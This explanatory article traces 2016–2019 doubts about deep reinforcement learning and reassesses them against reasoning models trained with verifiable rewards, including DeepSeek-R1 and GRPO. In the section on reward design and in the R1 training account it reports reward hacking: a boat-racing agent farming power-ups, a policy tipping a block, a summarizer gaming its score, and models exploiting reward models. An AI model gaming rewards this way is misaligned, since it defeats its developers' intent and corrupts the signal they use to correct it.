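# Deep reinforcement learning skepticism of 2016–2019, reassessed after reasoning models

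## What skeptics doubted about deep reinforcement learning, 2016–2019

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a deep neural network chooses the actions. Deep RL became famous through games. In 2015 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In March 2016 its Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the strongest player of the previous decade, by four games to one. Many researchers saw these results as a first step toward general AI. Between 2016 and 2019, others, including several who worked on deep RL themselves, argued that the method was too wasteful, unstable and narrow to get there.

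The argument has since resumed. Language models advanced for some years with little RL. Developers then began using RL to train them on problems whose answers a program can check, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described as the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Either the old doubts were wrong, or they were right about something that has changed. Determining which requires knowing exactly what the skeptics claimed.

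### Learning from reward in a small game

In Pong, an early video game, two paddles hit a ball back and forth across a screen. Suppose a neural network controls one paddle and an ordinary program controls the other. Many times a second, the network takes in the picture on the screen and outputs a probability of moving up, say 0.6. The computer then moves the paddle up with that probability and down otherwise. Each move is an *action*, and the rule that turns the picture into probabilities is the *policy*. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, which here means playing a single point. When it ends, the network receives a *reward* of 1 for winning the point or 0 for losing it.

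Training adjusts the weights, the many numbers inside the network that fix its policy. Say the network plays 100 episodes and wins 10 of them, for an average reward of 0.1. A won episode is then 0.9 better than average and a lost one 0.1 worse. For every action in an episode, the training algorithm shifts the weights in the direction that makes this action more probable in this situation, multiplied by how far the episode came out above or below the average:

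Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, R for the episode's reward, b for the average reward, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The network then plays another 100 episodes with its slightly altered weights, and the process repeats. This is a policy-gradient method. DeepMind's Atari program, the deep Q-network (DQN), instead learned to predict the total future reward that would follow each action, and mostly took the action with the highest prediction.

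The reward carries little information about which moves were good. A point may take a hundred moves, perhaps only one of which decided it, and the formula raises the probability of all hundred alike. It takes many episodes for the useful moves to gain more probability than the rest. The network also cannot learn without some successes, because if it loses all 100 episodes, every reward equals the average, R − b is zero, and the weights do not change.

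A reward given only for success is *sparse*. Designers can make learning easier with a *shaped* reward, which also rewards progress toward the goal, such as by giving a little each time the paddle touches the ball. The network then gets a signal long before it wins a point. But because each touch adds reward, a policy that keeps the rally going forever may collect more than one that wins.

From 2016 to 2019, researchers usually started deep RL from random weights, so agents at first acted at random. This was partly a matter of principle. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a post on DeepMind's website, described agents that build their own knowledge from raw inputs, without hand-made features or rules of thumb. A designer who builds in human ideas about a game may also build in human mistakes. But there was also little else to start from. Researchers could build an image classifier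 by adapting a network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled images, but they had nothing comparable for choosing actions.

### The expectation at stake

Silver wrote the ambition as an equation in his tutorial slides, also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning*: "RL + DL = general intelligence", where DL is deep learning. RL supplies the objective, choosing actions that maximize future reward, and deep learning supplies the means of reaching it. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) later stated the idea most fully in *Reward is enough*, where they hypothesized that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception and learning, serve to maximize reward.

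On this view, a general AI would be a deep RL agent that maximized reward. Skeptics doubted that deep RL could learn much outside games, in which case it would not produce such an agent. They also doubted that designers could write down a reward that captured what they wanted, so if such an agent were built, it might pursue the wrong thing.

### The doubts

The fullest list of doubts came from a researcher in the field, Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Irpan (2018) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that whenever someone asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he said it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. He was criticizing how deep RL behaved in practice, not RL in general.

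The failure he met most often was poor exploration: a policy settles early on something mediocre and stops trying anything else. One simulated two-legged runner learned to get along on its back. Irpan's guess was that falling forward had at first paid better than standing still, and that a backflip had then paid slightly more. From there, wriggling along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. Researchers had proposed plenty of remedies, such as extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and as far as he knew none worked consistently. DeepMind's own results held an extreme case. In a chart that Silver published, DQN scores 0% of the human level on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must make several correct moves in a row before any reward comes. (Silver also reported breakthroughs on that game, with methods that add a reward of the program's own making.)

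Irpan also argued that deep RL needed far too many attempts to learn. The best Atari program at the time took about 83 hours of play to reach human level on the median game, which most people can do in minutes. He estimated that a DeepMind project on simulated running and jumping used about 6,400 processor-hours. He conceded that this doesn't matter where experience is easy to generate, as it is in games, but in most real settings it is hard to generate.

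Results were also unstable. Three of his ten runs on a simple pendulum task failed, even though only the random numbers differed between runs. He suspected this happened because a policy gathers its own training data. A run that finds good episodes early gets better data and improves faster, while one that doesn't find any in time collapses and learns nothing.

Simpler methods often did as well or better. Irpan cited a 2012 robot controller that needed no training because it planned its movements in real time with a physics simulator. He also noted that ordinary tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, outscored DQN at Atari. He admitted that the comparison was unfair, because both methods had a perfect model of the world and DQN did not. Results from random search and evolution, which broadly work by trying random changes to the weights and favoring the ones that score well,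 were harder to dismiss. Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, noted in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018) that several groups had found these methods roughly level with deep RL on its own standard tests.

Policies tended to work only in the environment where they were trained. Irpan observed that an Atari network mastered a single game and that nobody expected the skill to transfer. He also described an experiment by Marc Lanctot and colleagues in which pairs of agents learned laser tag by playing against each other. When the researchers matched an agent with an opponent from another run that differed only in its random seed, the skill largely vanished. Irpan granted that training on a wide range of environments should fix this in principle, but he did not think deep RL could yet handle a diverse set of tasks.

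He also thought the reward must capture exactly what the designer wants and still be learnable. A shaped reward encourages *reward hacking*, in which a program earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a boat-racing program collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. In a Lego-stacking experiment, the reward for lifting a block depended on the height of its bottom face, and the policy learned to tip the block over. Researchers at Salesforce trained a summarizing program on ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries. It reached the highest score of the models they compared but produced strings of sentence fragments. A sparse reward closes some of these loopholes but brings back the exploration problem, so the two doubts are harder to answer together than separately.

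Deep RL was also little used in practice. The best examples Irpan could find in real products were two Google projects, one to cut the power consumption of data centers and one to automate the building of image-recognition models. In *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, Shie Mannor, an RL researcher at the Technion in Israel, called solving Go or the video game Dota 2 a great exercise in scale that does little to bring real-world systems closer. He argued that an engineer needs a system that can explain its decisions, cope with changed conditions, detect when it is performing badly, and work with other components over years of service. He thought DQN-type programs met only one of his requirements, which was to improve with more data and computing power.

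### Starting from scratch

Kurenkov thought the systems' narrowness, brittleness and need for so much data had a single cause. They were trained by what he called "pure RL", in which a system starts with only a list of possible actions and must learn everything else from the reward. In The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he asked readers to imagine a person who has never played any game and whose friend explains the legal moves of a board game but not their meaning or the scoring. The person keeps losing and just manages to win after some weeks and many thousands of games. Kurenkov saw no good reason to make machines learn this way when no person does.

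The obvious counterexample to this skepticism was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that reached superhuman play without learning from human games. Kurenkov answered that Go might be the hardest of the easy problems. Nothing in it is hidden or left to chance, the score is clear, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. He granted that Dota 2 was far more complex and that OpenAI's program had beaten a human team at it, but the training took 128,000 processor cores, 256 graphics chips and thousands of years' worth of play.

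The board-game story is an analogy and does not prove much by itself. In Go, easily generated experience made up for the missing knowledge, and Kurenkov did not show that it could never do so elsewhere. Unlike a list of failures, though, his diagnosis makes a prediction, that a better starting point should ease several of the troubles together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached the same diagnosis with hindsight. In *Import AI 437*, Clark (2025) wrote that the old bet had been to train agents in ever richer game-like worlds until general intelligence emerged, and that its critical flaw was starting them from a blank slate. It produced extraordinary and terribly expensive game players. By 2025, he added, developers were again putting agents into simulated worlds, but now with a large pretrained model underneath.

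### What the skeptics did not say

None of them said that deep RL could never work. Irpan saw no reason why it couldn't, given more time, and told readers to ask him again in a few years. Kurenkov wanted work on pure RL to go on, as a complement to other methods. What Irpan did say was that many things had to go right at once, and he tried to name them by asking what the successes had in common and which lines of research looked promising. Four of his conditions matter most for what came later:

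- Experience is cheap, so that the system can make an almost unlimited number of attempts.
- The reward is clean, learnable and hard to game, as when a program wins or loses a two-player game.
- The system starts with good priors, meaning knowledge from elsewhere that makes sensible behavior likely from the outset.
- RL serves only as the fine-tuning step, on a model that has already learned most of what it needs in another way.

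He did not think any one of them was strictly necessary. His best example was neural architecture search, in which an RL program proposes designs for neural networks and is rewarded according to the accuracy of the resulting networks. Each attempt took a lot of computation because it meant training a whole network, but the program found a state-of-the-art design after 12,800 attempts, where other tasks took millions. The reward reflected even a gain in accuracy from 70% to 71%, and it measured exactly what the designers cared about.

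Irpan's example of fine-tuning was the first AlphaGo, which learned to predict the moves of human experts before it improved by RL. The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning*, the second half of Kurenkov's essay, proposes much the same approach, in which prior experience and instructions supply a first guess at the task and the reward is used to test and refine it. Both men were vaguer about where the prior knowledge would come from. Irpan expected a prior for real-world tasks to be very hard to design and hoped that metalearning, in which a system practices on many tasks to learn new ones quickly, could provide one. Kurenkov also favored metalearning, along with systems that follow instructions for tasks they have never tried. Neither proposed a model trained to predict text from the internet, which later supplied the prior knowledge.

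Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works – Now What?* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan had listed, with methods that needed fewer samples, learned from human preferences and coped with unfamiliar situations. But Tessler focused mainly on simulated robots, and his own results suggest that instability remained a problem. An algorithm that earlier work had reported as failing completely on a simulated humanoid became competitive with the best ones once he tuned its settings.

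Irpan's conditions help determine which later successes count as evidence against the doubts. If a language model already trained on a good deal of mathematics improves through RL on problems that a program can check quickly and in bulk, all four conditions hold, or nearly hold, and the result is roughly what he forecast. That result counts against the doubts only to the extent that RL also works where a condition fails, such as where each attempt is slow or expensive, or where no program can judge the answer.

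| Doubt | Claim that evidence can test | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Training settles on poor behavior and does not find better behavior that the policy rarely or never tries | Irpan |
| Samples | Learning takes far more attempts than most real tasks allow | Irpan, Kurenkov |
| Instability | Runs with identical settings differ so much that results are hard to reproduce | Irpan |
| Simpler rivals | Planning, random search or evolution does as well for less trouble | Irpan, Kurenkov |
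| Overfitting | A policy trained in one environment fails in others | Irpan, Kurenkov |
| Reward | Designers cannot write a reward that is both learnable and exactly what they want | Irpan |
| Practical use | Success in games leads to few useful systems | Mannor, Irpan |

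## How reasoning models are trained

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers pretrain it on text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply RL. They first used RL to make language models' answers suit people's preferences, and since 2024 they have also used it to make the answers correct. Until 2023, the way language models were trained seemed to favor the skeptics.

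### Pretraining on text

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over a huge number of web pages and books, and at each position the training algorithm raises the probability of the token that followed. In a sentence that begins "Water boils at", the model is corrected on its predictions after "Water", after "boils" and after "at". Pretraining needs no trial and error and no reward, because the text already contains the right next token. The result is a *base model*. To generate text with it, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

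Base models learned from this alone to translate, summarize, write simple programs and answer questions on most subjects. That was awkward for anyone who had expected general ability to emerge from agents playing in game worlds. It fit an analogy that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had presented at a 2016 conference. If intelligence is a cake, he said, unsupervised learning (from unlabeled data) is the bulk of it, supervised learning (from examples that people have labeled) is the icing, and RL is the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the analogy and the dispute that followed.

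The cake analogy was based on how much information each example gives the learner. In *A Path to AI*, his slides for a talk the next month, LeCun (2017) estimated this at a few bits for some RL examples, 10 to 10,000 bits per example in supervised learning, and millions of unreliable bits when a machine predicts any part of its input from the rest. In Pong, a whole point yields one bit, won or lost, while a network that predicted the next screen would get a correction for every pixel. LeCun added that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can be.

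He also wrote that the cake was not a jab at RL, which his own laboratory worked on. The same slide has a sharper remark, that model-free RL (RL in which the program has no model of how the world responds to its actions) works in games but not really in the real world. Researchers at DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, showed the picture in a 2017 talk to argue that rewards need not be rare. His example was hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever happened in an attempt as if it had been the goal, so that even a failed attempt yields some reward.

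LeCun was thinking mainly of video. His slides show programs that predict the next frames of a film, and Synced reports that in 2019 he still thought this worked poorly. He was right that most of the learning would come from prediction, but it came from predicting text, which turned out to be easier.

### RLHF as a thin last layer

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as in a page of exercises, instead of answering it. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes how OpenAI addressed this for the first ChatGPT. In the first step, *supervised fine-tuning*, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, to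 give any answer a single score.

RL begins only at this point. The language model is the policy, each token is an action, and an episode is one answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

PPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In RLHF, it also penalizes the model for drifting from the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. Raschka says the aim is to tune the model to preferences, not to retrain it.

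The training stages closely match LeCun's cake analogy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains openly documented language models, makes the comparison in *Lecture 5* of his course on the subject, equating pretraining with the cake, supervised fine-tuning with the icing and RL with the cherry.

By 2023, the skeptics looked right on most counts. Models got their broad ability from pretraining, and RL mainly adjusted the manner of their answers, such as how helpful they were or what content the models would not produce. Developers did not rely on RL to discover how to do anything hard, so RLHF provided little evidence about exploration. Irpan had recommended this arrangement, with RL used only for fine-tuning. Doubts about deep RL's practical use did weaken, because it helped train ChatGPT, which millions of people used. Reward was still a problem, since nobody can write a formula for a good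 answer and a reward model only estimates which answers people would prefer.

### A verifier in place of the reward model

For some questions nobody needs to estimate. A program can check whether a sum is correct or whether code runs properly. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses such a program, the *verifier*, to supply the reward. One round of training goes like this:

1. The developer takes a question with a checkable answer, for example the sum of all prime numbers below 20.
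2. The model writes a group of answers to it. Because the program draws each token at random, the answers differ, and some may be right and others wrong.
3. The verifier finds the final answer in each text, usually in a box or after a fixed phrase, and compares it with the known result, 77. It ignores the working.
4. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
5. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens of the better answers become more likely and those of the worse ones less likely.

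The next round uses new questions and the slightly altered model. For programming tasks, the verifier is a set of tests. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the verifier runs the function for a few values of n and gives 1 only if every result is correct.

These examples come from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that accompanies Lambert's course. Lambert also worked on the 2024 paper on the language model Tülu 3, which gave RLVR its name. His team first planned to call it RL with ground truth rewards, but code often has no single true answer to compare with, only a way to check whether a program is correct. For example, many different programs can compute Fibonacci numbers correctly. The team trained Tülu 3 with ordinary PPO and a reward for correct answers, and Lambert stresses that the model kept its other abilities while it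 improved.

He regards the underlying idea as almost the textbook definition of RL. Researchers had been training language models on the correctness of their answers since at least 2022, but on a smaller scale or in ways that somewhat reduced the models' general ability. By his account, the first models to use the method successfully were OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is the better evidence because DeepSeek described its training method in detail, while OpenAI did not publish its own.

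### Scoring answers against each other

PPO normally requires another network, about as large as the language model, which estimates partway through an answer how much reward is still to come. Such estimates are hard to learn when the only reward arrives at the end, and harder when the model may revise or contradict its earlier steps. DeepSeek used an algorithm of its own, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which does without this network. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

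Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean r) / std r

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation (std) cover all the answers in the group. Aᵢ is the answer's *advantage*, which plays the same role as R − b did for Pong. A positive value makes the answer's tokens more likely, and a negative value makes them less likely.

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

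| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer in a group and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, as with the 100 lost episodes in Pong. Developers choose questions to avoid such groups. Lambert reports that many teams test the model on each question beforehand and keep those it solves about 20% to 80% of the time. He also reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open reasoning model he worked on, threw out groups with identical rewards and replaced them.

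Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as with the moves in Pong, so the update also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a correct solution.

GRPO, like PPO, restrains how much training changes the model in two ways. The first is a limit on the credit for changing a token's probability. If the limit is 20% and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote a correct answer, training on that answer earns no credit for raising the probability above 0.12. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a very small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. This let the model move a long way from its starting point, whereas the penalty in RLHF had kept it close.

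### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In the central experiment, DeepSeek trained a precursor to R1 by applying RL directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). They were testing whether a language model could learn to reason without people showing it how. They suspected that human examples would restrict what the model tried, since people leave out much of their checking and second thoughts when they write up a solution.

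The team prompted the model to think first and then answer, in marked sections, without suggesting how to think. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to proper use of the sections. The team did not use a reward model because they had found that the model being trained learns to exploit one during large-scale RL.

At each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek's questions for this kind of training, listed in the paper's supplement, cover mathematics, programming, natural science and logic, and every one has an answer that a program can check. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check.

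The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students in which every answer is a number. The share of the model's attempts that were right rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The average human contestant scored 37.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which the company had made from the same base model by the conventional method of supervised fine-tuning and RL, scored 39.2%.

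The AIME problems appeared before July 2024, when the training data for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model ends, so the data might include some of them. Guo and colleagues removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but they acknowledge that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high school olympiad is a better test because it took place after the data ends. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so memorized answers cannot explain most of the improvement.

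The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor length. The model increasingly checked its results, went back over steps and tried other approaches. The team counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. But longer answers contain more of most words, so this count alone does not show that the model checked itself more often per token.

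The reward led the model to write longer answers, but the designers set the maximum length. After step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled that maximum from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. The word "wait" became common at around the same time. Their claim that the lengthening came from the model's own adaptation and not from any outside change is therefore too strong.

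The training took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. That cost $202,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The further work to produce the finished R1 added $92,000. Neither figure includes the cost of pretraining the base model, a 671-billion-weight network that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Guo and colleagues call their method pure RL because they don't train the model on worked solutions after pretraining. Kurenkov's sense of pure RL is stricter and means learning everything from the reward, whereas their model had already been trained on a large part of the internet. They note in the supplement that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and that this is why the base model could already generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's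 models.

R1-Zero thus met all four of Irpan's conditions. Its attempts were easy to generate and check, its reward was clean, its prior knowledge was vast, and RL came last. The result shows how much RL could achieve under the conditions he considered favorable, but it does not refute him. With a reward of a few bits per answer, the model went from about one right answer in six to more than three in four, and few people would have expected so large a gain from so little feedback. Contrary to the worry about exploration, training neither stalled nor settled on a mediocre habit, even though the reward for correctness came only at the end. Whether RL gave the model new abilities or made occasional successes reliable is a separate dispute.

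As a product R1-Zero was poor. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, was hard to read, and satisfied the format instructions in only 46.6% of the prompts in a standard test. For R1 itself, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated the two kinds of training:

| Stage of R1 | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% |
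| RL, mostly with verifiers | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| RL with verifiers and reward models | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The first stage shows that imitation can also teach a good deal of reasoning, although many of its examples began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which other models and human editors cleaned up. In the last stage, the team used the reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use encouraged reward hacking. RLVR became a large new stage alongside RLHF, and other developers soon adopted much the same sequence.

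### What changed from Atari and robots

The update rule is close to the one for Pong. Almost everything around it is different:

- **The starting point.** A network with random weights, like the early Atari agents, would write random tokens and practically never solve an AIME problem, so it would learn nothing from this reward. The base model was right about 16% of the time before any RL.
- **The actions.** A robot's actions are forces on its joints, and it has to learn their effects in a world of friction and delay. A language model's action is a token, and the only effect is that the text becomes one token longer. Nothing about the situation is hidden from the model, apart from the answer. Text can also express a plan, a calculation or a correction, so the same actions serve for algebra and for programming.
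- **Starting again.** A developer can put the same question to the model 16 times from exactly the same position. Games allow this as well, but someone has to put a robot back on its feet. GRPO depends on it, because comparing answers is only fair if they all had the same beginning.
- **The reward.** Many Atari games pay out points throughout, and designers usually gave simulated robots a shaped reward for progress. RLVR usually gives one reward for an answer of thousands of tokens. By the standards of 2018 this is very sparse, and it works because the model's starting point makes some successes likely.

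The last difference made the choice Irpan described between shaped and sparse rewards easier. Pretraining made sparse rewards easier to find, so designers had less need for shaped ones.

### From single answers to agents

R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. Guo and colleagues thought that an RL environment for tool use would not be hard to build, and they expected the next version to have this skill. R1 also improved little over DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. It solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports from open-source projects, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, while its AIME score was twice DeepSeek-V3's. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on software engineering tasks because testing a change to a large program takes a long time, which slows RL down.

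In 2025 and 2026, developers extended RLVR to models that act through tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, a program that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. To repair a bug, for example, the model writes a command to open a file, and the harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit to one line and a command to run the tests. The harness carries out both and adds the error messages to the input, and the model tries again. This may go on for dozens of rounds before the verifier runs a final set of tests and gives the reward.

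The training loop can stay the same for agents. The developer starts a group of them on copies of the same broken program, gives a reward of 1 to those whose repair passes the tests and 0 to the rest, and computes the advantages as before. Only the tokens that the model wrote count as its actions, because the harness supplied the others. But an episode now includes many decisions with real consequences, such as deleting a file, so it looks much more like what deep RL researchers meant by an agent in an environment.

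Lambert traces the change through models with published weights. In July 2025 the developers of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 reported using RL to train agent skills as well as reasoning and chat. In December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 combined long reasoning with tool use, and the company stopped making separate reasoning models. The releases of early 2026 were built mainly for agent tasks. Kimi K2.5, released in January, could divide a task among a swarm of agents, and GLM-5.1, released in April, was designed to run longer and more stably without supervision.

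Long episodes bring back some of the old difficulties. Generating attempts was already the slow part of training models that only write answers. For Olmo 3, it took 5 to 14 times as much computation as updating the weights, and the chips doing the updates were idle about three quarters of the time. Many developers now let the model keep generating while training continues, so it learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. Long episodes also make it harder to tell which of several hundred actions earned a single reward at the end. Some developers who had dropped the penalty for drifting when training on mathematics have restored it for agents to keep training stable.

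Rewards have also become harder to verify. Tests can show whether a repair works, but not whether a research report is good. Lambert says developers now combine verifiers with other graders, such as written lists of criteria, and that the neat division between RLHF and RLVR is mostly a teaching device. Two of Irpan's conditions, easily generated attempts and a reward that is hard to game, therefore hold less well for agents than they did for R1-Zero. In spring 2026, Lambert still considered it an open question whether agents would need fundamentally different training methods.

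## How a pretrained model finds reward, and whether it finds anything new

Irpan worried that a policy might never succeed, and so have nothing to learn from, or might get stuck on behavior that earns a little reward early, like Irpan's upside-down runner. Pretraining removes much of the first risk, because a base model already solves many problems some of the time. Researchers still disagree about whether RL then teaches a model to solve problems that were out of its reach or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

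### The odds of a first success

With GRPO, a question teaches the model nothing if every answer in its group is wrong. If the model solves the question with probability p on each attempt, a group of G answers contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Average number of groups until the first success |
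|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

A success rate of 1% is therefore enough to learn from, but a rate of one in a million is practically useless. At one in a million, the 5.3 million answers DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote during its whole training would have included about five correct ones. If a network with random weights chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular five-token sequence about once in 10²⁵ attempts.

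Pretraining also changes what the model tries. A base model explores by writing several plausible solutions, whereas an untrained robot jerks its joints at random. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this prior knowledge a double-edged sword. There are so many more possible texts than possible games of Atari or Go that RL from scratch would almost never find a reward. Pretraining solves this problem, but an answer far from what the base model would normally write is usually nonsense and earns nothing, so training mostly reinforces the kinds of answers the model already favored.

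An average success rate also hides large differences between problems. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the AIME, but a model with that average may solve some problems nearly always and others never. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model always fails would extend its abilities most but give no signal. Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, practice on easier ones may raise its success rate on a hard one from zero to a rate at which a group of 16 attempts is likely to include a success.

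Developers can also raise a model's success rate above zero by training it to imitate worked solutions. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that developers generally avoid imitation after that point and let the model learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it would be copying.

### Yao's argument that priors came first

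In *The Second Half*, an essay on his website, then-OpenAI researcher Shunyu Yao (2025) divides RL into three parts: the algorithm, the environment in which the agent acts, and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Yao writes that for decades researchers worked mainly on algorithms and hardly thought about priors. OpenAI's early plan was to improve the environments, so it built a standard collection of games and then tried to turn the web and the whole computer into a game. RL succeeded at Dota 2 and at controlling a robotic hand, but it came nowhere near solving computer use, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao argues that the missing part was the priors, which arrived with GPT-2 and GPT-3 and did not come from RL.

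In 2019, Yao used GPT-2 as the starting point for an agent that played text adventure games. A pretrained model was not enough, because the agent still took millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not carry over to new ones. Yao thought people do better at an unfamiliar game because they can reason before they act. For instance, they can work out that a dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that a locked chest may contain one.

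Yao counts reasoning as an action, though it changes nothing in the outside world. In classical RL this looks like a terrible idea. An agent choosing at random between two boxes, one empty and one holding $1 million, can expect $500,000. With an unlimited number of empty boxes added, it can expect nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there is no limit to their number and none earns a reward directly. Yao explains that an agent with the right priors has seen such boxes before and has learned which ones help it find the money. He concludes that once the priors and the reasoning are in place, the algorithm may be the most trivial part.

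Yao admits that he cannot fully explain why this works, and he reports no experiment that separates the parts. The 2019 agent used a model that was small by later standards, so it may have failed because of weak priors as much as the lack of reasoning. The claim about algorithms has better support. Yue and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-weight model with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and tested each version on 821 olympiad-level problems. The success rate rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, so which algorithm they used mattered much less than whether they used RL at all.

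### Improvement from random rewards

If the ability comes mainly from pretraining, a poor reward might bring it out just as well as a good one. Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics, with several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

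A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so on average right and wrong answers get the same advantage, zero. Shao and colleagues trace the improvement from random rewards to the limit that GRPO places on each update. A 20% limit lets a rare token's probability rise only slightly, but a token at 0.90 would have a ceiling of 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random updates therefore tend to favor whatever the model already does most. When the team removed the limit, the improvement largely disappeared.

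In Qwen, training happened to favor a good habit. The model often worked through problems by writing Python programs, though it could not run them, and it was more accurate when it wrote one. Training raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the open model OLMo, had this habit to a lesser degree, and the same rewards mostly did not improve them.

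So about three quarters of this model's improvement with correct rewards required no information about which answers were correct. The model already had that ability before RL. Correct rewards still matter, since they did best on Qwen and most other models did not improve without them. The result is mainly a reason to be cautious about the evidence on RLVR, because much of that research uses Qwen models. Alibaba has also not published their training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the test problems.

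### Counting the problems a model can solve

To find out whether RL adds abilities, researchers need to measure what the base model could already do. They usually use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Accuracy on a single attempt is too strict a measure, because a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has some ability to solve it.

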